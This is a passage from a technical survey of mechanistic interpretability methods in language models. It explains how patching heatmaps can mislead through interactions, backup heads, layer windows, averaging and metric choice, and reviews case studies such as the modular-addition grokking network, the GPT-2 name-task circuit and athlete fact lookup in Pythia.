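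Weight patching has its own bias towards early components, which depend less on other trained components. A patched activation reflects everything the trained model computed before it, whereas a patched weight receives inputs from the base model. Suppose training changed how a head in a middle layer uses a signal from newly trained early neurons. If only that head's weights were copied into the base model, the head would never receive the signal and would score close to zero. The method may also favour neurons over heads, because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output matrices. They left out the key and value matrices because several heads can share them.

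There are other limits:

- The method needs two models with the same architecture, and it can find only what differs between them. An ability that the base model already had would not appear.
- The six instructions were those for which the extracted direction worked well enough. Others in the same benchmark gave directions too weak to use.
- Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, so screening relies on a gradient approximation. It recovered 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest.

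Nief and colleagues used a more closely matched pair of models to study where a model recalls facts about invented films. Both models were trained on the same kind of text, but only one learned the relations under test. At the last token, moving the attention output matrix and the MLP weights from the informed model into the other recovered nearly as much as moving all the attention and MLP weights. The remaining attention weights made little difference, as long as the receiving model had already learned the form of the task. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that disabling attention did more harm than disabling MLPs. The two results are compatible if much of attention's importance comes from the information it carries, which disabling it also removes.

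Deleting a component's weights is a weaker test than patching the component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two prompts, while deletion measures the size of its contribution on one prompt. Suppose two components each add 3 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, for totals of 6 and −2. Patching either component into the corrupted run raises the total from −2 to 2, which flips the answer. Deleting either one leaves totals of 3 and −1, so neither answer changes. A deletion that leaves the answer unchanged therefore does not show that the component only carries information.

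### Whether routing counts as computation

One reply to all this is that choosing what information to move is itself a computation. An attention head's output is a weighted sum:

head output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at an earlier or current position j, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) explains that f is linear if the attention weights and the rescaling of the input are treated as fixed. Under that assumption, the head looks like a set of channels. But the model computes the attention weights by comparing vectors at different positions, and the answer may depend entirely on that comparison.

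In the task with Mary and John, whether the name-copying heads carry information or compute it depends on what we want to explain. The correct name is already in the prompt, so the model only has to select it. Wang and colleagues found a group of heads that steers the name-copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. The name-copying heads are carriers if we are explaining where the word "Mary" comes from, but if we are explaining how the model chooses Mary over John, their attention weights are part of the computation, along with the heads that influence them.

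A component's role can also change with the task. In Guo, Du and Chen's experiments on factual prompts, swapping the first MLP layer's output did more damage than deleting it. On the task with two names, deleting it did more damage, and attention in layers 9 and 10 became the main place where wrong content was harmful. Calling a component a carrier makes little sense without saying which information it carries and for which behaviour.

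However, routing need not occupy a separate part of the model. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a component that maps the outcome of a test to an answer, whatever the two answers are. They found directions in the activations that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had practically no effect on another pair of words. In Gemma-3-4B, their search also selected the same first five heads whether the donor changed the number or the rule. The model clearly applies the rule, but they found no reusable component that does so for arbitrary words.

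### What would settle a case

Settling a case requires a definite alternative and a test on which the two accounts disagree. For the last MLP in the landmark models, the alternatives are that it looks up the city or that it translates a city found earlier. They make different predictions:

| Test | If the last MLP looks up the city | If it translates a city found earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the city from the MLP's input, for landmarks outside the decoder's training set | No better than guessing | Accurate |
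| Change how the MLP responds to its input on the Colosseum prompt | The Pantheon stays in Rome | The Pantheon moves too |
| Move only this MLP's weights into a model that has learned the task but not the city | The model answers "Rome" | The model still cannot answer |
| Move only the early MLP's weights into that model | The model still cannot answer | The model answers "Rome" |

The predictions for the Pantheon assume that the first model represents the two landmarks separately and that the second represents their city the same way for both. Real models are unlikely to fit either description exactly. The vector for "Colosseum" may already contain some information about Italy before any layer identifies the city, and several layers may each contribute part of the answer. Results between the two predictions would then be correct, and the useful finding would be how much each component adds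 to the information it receives.

For the middle heads that Sun and colleagues describe as routing an instruction, the most direct test would be to copy the early neurons' trained weights into the base model, first alone and then with the heads' trained weights. If adding the heads' weights restores no more of the behaviour, the base model's own heads can already carry the signal, and training needed to change only the early neurons that produce it. If adding them restores much more, training also changed how the heads select or transform the signal, and low scores for the individual heads would have hidden that change.

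## How patching heatmaps are misread

Papers usually present patching results as a heatmap, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Each cell's colour shows the effect of patching the activation at that layer and position in a separate run, so a six-token prompt in a 48-layer model takes 288 patched runs. To average over prompts of different lengths, researchers line up positions by their role, such as the last token of the subject.

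A patching experiment gives little support for reading a bright cell in its heatmap as a place where something is and a dark cell as a place where nothing is. A small invented grid illustrates this.

### What one grid supports

Suppose that a model has 12 layers and that each landmark's name is a single token. A researcher patches the residual stream from "The Colosseum is in" into a run on "The Louvre is in", with these effects:

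| Position patched | Before layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 8 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Final token ("in") | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The setup guarantees both values of 1.0, because patching the landmark's initial vector turns one prompt into the other, and the model computes its answer from the final token's last vector. It also guarantees the two zeros, because the word "in" starts with the same vector in both prompts, and no layer remains after layer 12 to carry a change from the landmark to the final token. A network with random weights would give the same four values, as long as its logit difference differs between the two prompts.

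The middle columns do depend on what the model learned. After layer 4 the answer still depends almost entirely on the landmark's position, and after layer 8 it depends mostly on the final token. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention in layers 5 to 8 must have moved most of the information the answer depends on. The grid does not show whether that information is the city or only the landmark's identity.

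Patching every position at once would give an effect of 1.0 in every column, because all later layers would start from the clean vectors. So *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

### A bright cell as the place of storage

The heatmap cells for layer 4 (0.95) and before layer 1 (1.0) are both bright because the residual stream carries information to later layers. The value of 0.95 therefore doesn't show that layer 4 stores the Colosseum's location. If it did, the value of 1.0 would be even better evidence that the initial token vector stores it. Patching each layer's output instead would only partly solve the problem, because some of those outputs also just pass information along.

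Some heatmap cells are bright on almost any task. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of their factual recall maps for GPT-2 XL, because the first MLP layer in GPT-2 strongly influences the output regardless of the task. Making the same heatmap for an unrelated task would reveal such cells.

A programming error can also make a whole map bright. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports patching effects above 1 at every layer of StableLM-2. The model's code organises its layers differently, so the saved activations did not line up with the layers that received them, and every patch inserted information from near the end of the network. The corners of a grid can help catch such errors. For example, if both prompts end in the same word, a patch at that word before the first layer must have no effect.

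### A blank cell as irrelevance

A cell is blank if the component does the same thing on both prompts, but it can also be blank because of how components combine. Suppose components A and B affect the answer only through a third component, C. A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. C may need both (AND), need only one (OR), or add up their contributions. The table gives the effect of patching either A or B alone.

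| How C combines A and B | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND arrangement, restoring A in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still off, while corrupting A in the clean run (noising) switches C off. In the OR arrangement, restoring A switches C on, while corrupting A has no effect because B keeps C on. A denoising map therefore leaves both AND inputs blank, and a noising map leaves both OR inputs blank. The simplest check on a blank cell is to patch in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda use the AND and OR cases to explain why researchers should choose the direction of patching deliberately.

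A few ordinary network operations are enough to make an OR arrangement. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are each 0 or 1 and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so the result is 1 if either input is 1. In a one-layer transformer built to compute this, none of the three automated search methods the paper tested found both inputs. A search that removes components one at a time may discard x because the output doesn't change, then keep y because removing it as well would change the output. If it had started with y, it would have kept x instead.

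In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. They tested these labels in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. Removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections almost always came from heads with the same function, while the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

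These labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps far more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will appear only on the noising list and look like AND connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore kept the two lists about the same length.

### Backup components

Some OR arrangements involve a backup component, which contributes little until another component fails. In the same name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

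Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any single-component measure taken in the intact model. They therefore delete the main heads first and score each remaining head by how much its importance grows:

backup score = size of its effect with the main heads deleted − size of its effect in the intact model

A backup head outranked a non-backup head 94% of the time on this score, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The improvement depended on which heads were deleted. Deleting sets of three other heads that did similar damage lowered the rate to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method requires already knowing the main heads, so it can explain a blank cell next to a known circuit but cannot find the circuit.

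Backups also make the main component look less important than it is, though they rarely hide it completely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for many heads in later layers, across model sizes and families, but deleting those heads still had a small but noticeable effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution, which would leave 30% visible.

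### Effects as shares of a whole

Patching effects sum to 100% only when the components' contributions are additive, so an effect of 0.4 does not imply that the other components account for the remaining 60% of the behaviour. For example, noising A and B separately gives each an effect of 100% in the AND arrangement and 0% in the OR arrangement.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output is d = a + b − ab. If a and b are both 0.5, the output is 0.75. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.25, so the two removal effects sum to 0.5. Keeping only one gives 0.5, so those two effects sum to 1.0. Neither sum matches the output, because the first subtracts ab twice and the second leaves it out.

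Shapley values divide the output into shares that do add up. Each value averages a component's effect over every combination of the other components being present or absent. In this example, each input's share is 0.375. But with k components, each value requires 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations, or 524,288 when k is 20.

The invented residual-stream grid also counts the same information again at every layer it passes through, so its landmark row sums to 2.25 and its final-token row to 1.75. Each column happens to sum to 1, but in a real model that would also require the effects of the two positions to be additive.

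*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* shows that any pair or larger group of components can interact, so individual scores may not predict the effect of patching them together. This matters because many studies use individual scores to choose a group of components. Researchers can check directly by patching the group and comparing the result with the sum of the individual effects. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that individual effects did not add up to the total in 10 of 16 comparisons in a model trained on single-cell data. The median lower bound on the discrepancy was 72.5% of the total effect.

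### A broad band that comes from the patching window

When single layers have weak effects, researchers often patch several neighbouring layers together and plot the result at the middle layer. This can make one important layer look like a band of important layers. If only layer 10 matters and the window covers five layers, every window centred on layers 8 to 12 includes it, so the plot shows an effect at all five. The bright first three layers in Zhang and Nanda's maps fit this pattern, since a five-layer window centred on any of them includes the first MLP layer.

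Patching a window of layers together also gives a higher peak than patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, the peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a joint patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that the layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. In either case, the effect comes from patching the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

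Patching a window of layers also distorts the heatmap near the model's first and last layers. Hase and colleagues found that a window of ten makes peaks pile up at layer 5 of GPT-J, because the window for layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10 while the window for layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5. With smaller windows, these peaks moved towards layer 1, and a similar cluster moved from layer 24 to layer 28. A reader should therefore see the single-layer map and at least one other window size before taking the position or width of a band seriously.

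### An average map as true of each prompt

A band can also come from averaging. Suppose ten facts each depend on a different layer, from layer 6 to layer 15, with an effect of 1 at that layer and 0 elsewhere. The average map shows an effect of 0.1 across all ten layers, although each fact depends on only one. Hase and colleagues found a wide spread of peaks across 652 facts, so this is a practical concern. Plotting the peak layer for each prompt beside the average would reveal this averaging effect.

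Circuits for individual prompts can differ even within one simple task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two prompts on which GPT-2 must choose a verb form that agrees with its subject. One begins "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the other "The teachers the parent". Researchers searched for a circuit on each prompt separately and found circuits with 712 and 754 connections. Of all the connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 12.6% appeared in both.

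The table shows how strongly the model preferred the right verb form, measured as a difference in probability, when it ran in full or with only one of the circuits active.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators …" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers …" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the first prompt made the model prefer the wrong form on the second. A single pair of prompts shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

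### Negative effects as noise

Some components have negative effects, meaning they push the model away from the right answer. Readers may dismiss them as noise, or miss them if the colour scale starts at 0, but some have an identifiable function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a token the model is already about to predict, if that token appeared earlier in the text. Leaving such heads out of a circuit can make the circuit seem better than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a researcher could find only half the helpful components, omit all the harmful ones, and still appear to recover the full behaviour.

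The choice of measure can also hide negative effects. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the repeated name with the other one, the average probability of the right name fell to 0.03. Since a probability cannot be negative, no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Their threshold for an important negative effect was −0.027, and one of the two heads reached only −0.022. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

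Negative effects may also help explain backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through no signal (λ = 0), to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). They then measured the contribution E of later parts of the model, which followed a straight line:

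E = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Of the 81 parts Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They selected parts whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of negative slopes is not typical of whole models.

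In an invented example with own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal run and 1 once the signal is gone. Someone who deleted the main neurons would see a component that had opposed the verdict begin to support it. This would look like a backup switching on, although neither own nor γ had changed. If own were 3, the component would contribute 0 in the normal run and 3 after the deletion, so a blank cell could also hide a component whose own contribution is cancelled by its response to the signal.

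*Copy Suppression* distinguishes backup heads from negative heads and reports that they compensate by different mechanisms. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten later heads they could test on the name task followed the same formula. The two findings are compatible because heads' contributions can change according to the same formula through different mechanisms.

A negative effect can be an artefact of the corruption method. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name with random noise, one early head appeared to hurt performance, although previous work had found that it helps by detecting the repetition. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, and the negative effect disappeared when they swapped names instead. A negative cell therefore needs the same checks as a positive one, including a test with another form of corruption.

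### One pair of prompts as the whole task

The corrupted prompt determines which difference the patch can transfer, so two heatmaps of the same task can highlight different components. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" either by changing the second "John" to "Mary" or by replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with random names. The table shows how many heads of three known types they found with each corruption, using the logit difference as the metric.

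| Names changed | Heads that copy the right name | Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | Heads that lower the right name's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Someone who saw only one of these maps would miss either most of the name-copying heads or all of the attention-steering heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes to the prompt to find out what each component tracks, and using a wide range of prompts to test a complete circuit.

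The circuit found can also depend on the form of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into variants, for example by the number of people in a sentence or by its syntax. For each variant, researchers found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, and for some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts.

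Two circuits can also look more or less alike depending on whether researchers compare components or connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study in which the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads, and notes that the study had no statistical controls. Two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently, so a low overlap between connections does not by itself establish two separate mechanisms. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative than comparing how the circuits look.

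### A picture that depends on the measure or the corruption

Probability tends to make peaks sharper than the logit difference does. Suppose a model chooses only between "Rome" and "Paris", with a logit difference of 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The probability of "Rome" is then 0.982 in the clean run and 0.018 in the corrupted run. Two patches raise the logit difference by 2 and by 6:

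| Logit difference after the patch | Probability of "Rome" | Effect in logit difference | Effect in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The stronger patch changes the logit difference three times as much as the weaker one, but it changes the probability more than eight times as much. A heatmap based on probability would show the stronger patch as a bright cell and the weaker one as a nearly blank cell.

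Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of such choices in 2023. In GPT-2 XL, they added up the effects of patching MLP layers at the last token of a landmark or other subject and compared the sum with that for the subject's middle tokens:

| Form of corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

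A ratio above 1 means the last token had the larger total effect. With noise, changing the measure alone reversed which part of the subject's name seemed to matter more. Causal tracing uses noise and probability, but editing experiments, as well as heatmaps, support its conclusion about the last token.

The form of corruption also changed which heads stood out. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and has to choose a number above 45. When effects were measured by probability, three heads had large positive effects with the year swapped, and seven did with noise added. Only two heads were in both groups.

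Noise appears to disrupt the model as well as remove the relevant information. On the name task, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer this attention brought the logit difference fully back after a swap, to 1.04 on the usual scale, but only to 0.49 after noise.

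Adding noise can also produce flatter peaks than swapping prompts does. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swapped prompts and the logit difference where possible. A finding is more convincing if it holds under both measures and both forms of corruption.

### Whether one band of layers is the site of recall

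Heatmaps of factual recall often show a continuous band of early or middle layers at the subject's last token. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested whether a model needs every layer in such a band. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. For each prompt, they searched for a path, meaning a set of layers that is enough to process the subject but is no longer enough if any layer is removed.

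Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The search has three steps:

1. Take the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all higher layers at the same positions, so that no further processing of the name takes place. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" marks the end of the path.
2. Start from the initial vectors for the name and feed them directly into the highest possible layer, up to that end point, that still leads to "German". The skipped layers receive values from a prompt about Bill Gates, so that any information they pass to later tokens points to "English".
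3. Take the output of the chosen layer and look for the next largest jump. Repeat until the name needs no more processing.

In the example, jumping straight to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, jumping to layer 4 worked, and the next successful jump was to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the limit from the first step to see whether deeper layers could also work.

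| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average end point | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Main path: average length, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: average end point | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
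| Alternative path: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Recall usually involved several layers in both models, so a single bright cell would be misleading. Nearly four fifths of the main paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with a third in LLaMA, so the evidence against a continuous band is much stronger in Qwen. The layers used also varied with the type of fact, so a heatmap averaged over many facts can hide gaps that exist for individual facts.

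The end of the path also did not always contain everything the model needed. Hochman and colleagues copied the subject's vectors from the end point into all later layers and gave the earlier layers values from the other subject. The model then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the main paths in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, later tokens also needed information from the subject at earlier points on the path.

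The layers within one path resemble an AND arrangement, because the answer needs all of them. The main and alternative paths resemble an OR arrangement. If a model can switch between paths by itself, a map made by noising one layer at a time could show no effect for important layers on either path. But the experiment reroutes the subject's vectors between layers, which never happens in a normal run. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether models ordinarily use the deeper paths or whether they are remnants of training.

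The search method also affects the result, because always taking the largest jump that works biases it towards paths with gaps. A jump counts as working whenever the right token stays on top, so a skipped layer may still have strengthened the answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave skipped layers the latest vectors from the path instead of those from another subject, path lengths barely changed, but the alternative path ended later on average, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in LLaMA and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The number of layers needed is therefore a more robust result than the depth of the alternative path.

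Hochman and colleagues suggest that these paths could explain why edits often succeed away from the layers that tracing highlights. If recall requires several steps, an edit may need to change only one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not edit the models. A direct test would edit each fact once at a layer on its own path and once at a nearby layer that the path skips.

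## Whether a located circuit is an understood computation

A heatmap that passes every check still only shows which components matter. To explain how a model produces a behaviour, researchers have to work out how those components form a circuit, and then which algorithm the circuit carries out. Each step involves a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
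|---|---|---|
| Important components | These heads and layers affect the behaviour | Patching effects |
| Circuit | These components and connections can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model | The behaviour survives when researchers disable everything else |
| Algorithm | The components compute certain intermediate values in a certain order | The values appear where the account predicts, and it also predicts outputs on new inputs and after interventions |

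A hypothetical circuit that adds two-digit numbers might have memorized every sum, or it might add the units, carry, and add the tens. Either circuit would still answer correctly with the rest of the model disabled. But only the carrying circuit needs an internal signal that is on for 27 + 15 and 38 + 44 and off for 21 + 15. Switching that signal off should change the answer to 27 + 15 from 42 to 32 and leave the answer to 21 + 15 at 36.

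A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may contain unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six published circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

### A network whose algorithm researchers recovered

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of a trained network. The network is a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized these first, and began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

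The trained network treats numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. The token vectors represent a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
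4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies w.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the two closest wrong answers would score 0.998. The closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding several frequencies widens the gap. This network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

If the account is right, the MLP should pass information to the logits along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues tested this prediction on the network's weights and activations. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits fitted this form with an error below 0.55%. The predicted sines and cosines of a + b explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along the ten directions.

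They then replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas, each a simple combination of sines and cosines of the two inputs. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 3%, and accuracy didn't change. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse than uniform guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training. They measured how well the network did with only its five frequencies and how badly it did without them, and found that the rotation circuit formed well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. They could not have worked out what to measure from a list of important components alone. Localization in the usual sense contributed almost nothing, because the network has only one attention layer and one MLP layer.

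Even here, part of the network remains unexplained, including about 15% of the neurons. The analysis took a lot of manual effort, although the network was small and had only one task. The result also does not hold for every network that performs modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in transformers of other depths and with other prime numbers, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

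Knowing every important component may also be of little help without the right mathematical description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines transformers that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier analyses used the same frequencies as for addition and found that the network seemed to use nearly all of them, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. But every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Ordering the numbers by exponent makes the frequencies sparse and reveals clear groups of neurons, which shows that the earlier difficulty came from the description rather than from missing components.

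### A circuit with roles for its heads

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. They propose that the circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with a three-step algorithm that identifies the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues tested some of the intermediate signals as well as the output. The heads that steer attention away from "John" could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred, so they built prompts that changed one signal and preserved the other. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. In the earlier heads that detect the repetition, changing the position signal in their output lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the steering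 heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. These results are evidence about what information the heads transmit, as well as which heads matter.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. The paper called this property faithfulness and recognized that it could not establish a complete account. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism.

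They therefore proposed a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares their average logit differences, F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The score should stay small for every set of heads K removed from both the circuit and the model. It did when heads were removed at random or a whole group at a time. But a search for the most damaging sets found scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Removing these sets affected the circuit very differently from the model, and the sets usually mixed heads from several groups in ways that made no obvious sense. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, yet its incompleteness was much easier to show.

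Wang and colleagues also left parts of the algorithm unexplained, including why the steering heads attend to the repeated name and what the MLP layers contribute. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them at once made the model unable to do the task.

The proposed algorithm correctly predicted a weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one the model has to complete. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

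This success is only partial. Taken literally, the algorithm would discard both names and have nothing to output, yet the model still preferred the correct name on about three quarters of these passages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the steering heads behave on these passages in ways their analysis does not cover. They also note that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

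### Fact lookup that researchers located but could not decode

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind closely located the computation that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, but they failed to work out its algorithm. They used 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Guo and colleagues later relied on the paper's account of fact lookup when they chose which layers to edit.

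They simplified the model one stage at a time:

- An attention head in layer 16 reads the sport at the last token of the athlete's name. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the output weights lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%.
- The first two attention layers bring the parts of the name together. For names with two tokens, the result is roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.
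- MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which the classifier can read the sport. With later attention layers at that position replaced by their averages, and no text before the name, the simplified model was still right about 85% of the time.

The remaining problem was to explain how five MLP layers turn names into sports. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognize whole names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, is on only for "Michael Jordan". It could then supply everything the model has learned about him. Google DeepMind's team derived three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed:

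| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The five layers work in parallel, so cutting the connections between them should do no harm | Performance dropped significantly, especially after cuts to connections from layer 2 |
| The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost unrelated from one fact to another |
| The neurons that affect the reading head directly should combine the two names themselves | For the median neuron, only about 23% of the combination happened in that neuron, and the rest came from earlier layers |

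For the last test, they compared a neuron's average response E to names that share both, one or neither part with "Michael Jordan":

excess = E(both) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

The excess is 0 if the neuron simply adds up the two parts, and 1 if it responds only to the full name. Measuring the excess before and after the neuron's nonlinear function shows how much of the combining the neuron does itself.

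Their other hypothesis was that early layers scramble the names to make them easier to tell apart, and later layers look up the results. A neuron that just adds up name parts cannot respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, and scrambling would remove this problem. Most of the MLP layers moved 60 to 70% of the way towards breaking the additive structure. But if the early layers only scrambled names, the sport would stay hidden until the lookup began. Probes instead showed that information about the sport increased fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also treated known names differently from unknown ones. A mixture of scrambling and lookup remains possible, but the team found this very hard to test.

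One neuron did have a readable role. It responds more strongly to baseball players, and replacing its output with the average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responds to "External" in the heading "External links" and to part of the word "goalkeeping", so its role in this task does not describe what it does elsewhere. One such neuron also does not explain how the layers store 1,500 facts.

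The team thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup, and suggested that there may be little to find. Addition follows a rule, and so does choosing the name that occurs only once, but knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone guess George Brett's sport. A network that has to memorize such pairs does not need to compute meaningful intermediate values. If they are right, the most accurate description of these layers may be a lookup table, which gives their outputs without explaining how the weights produce them.

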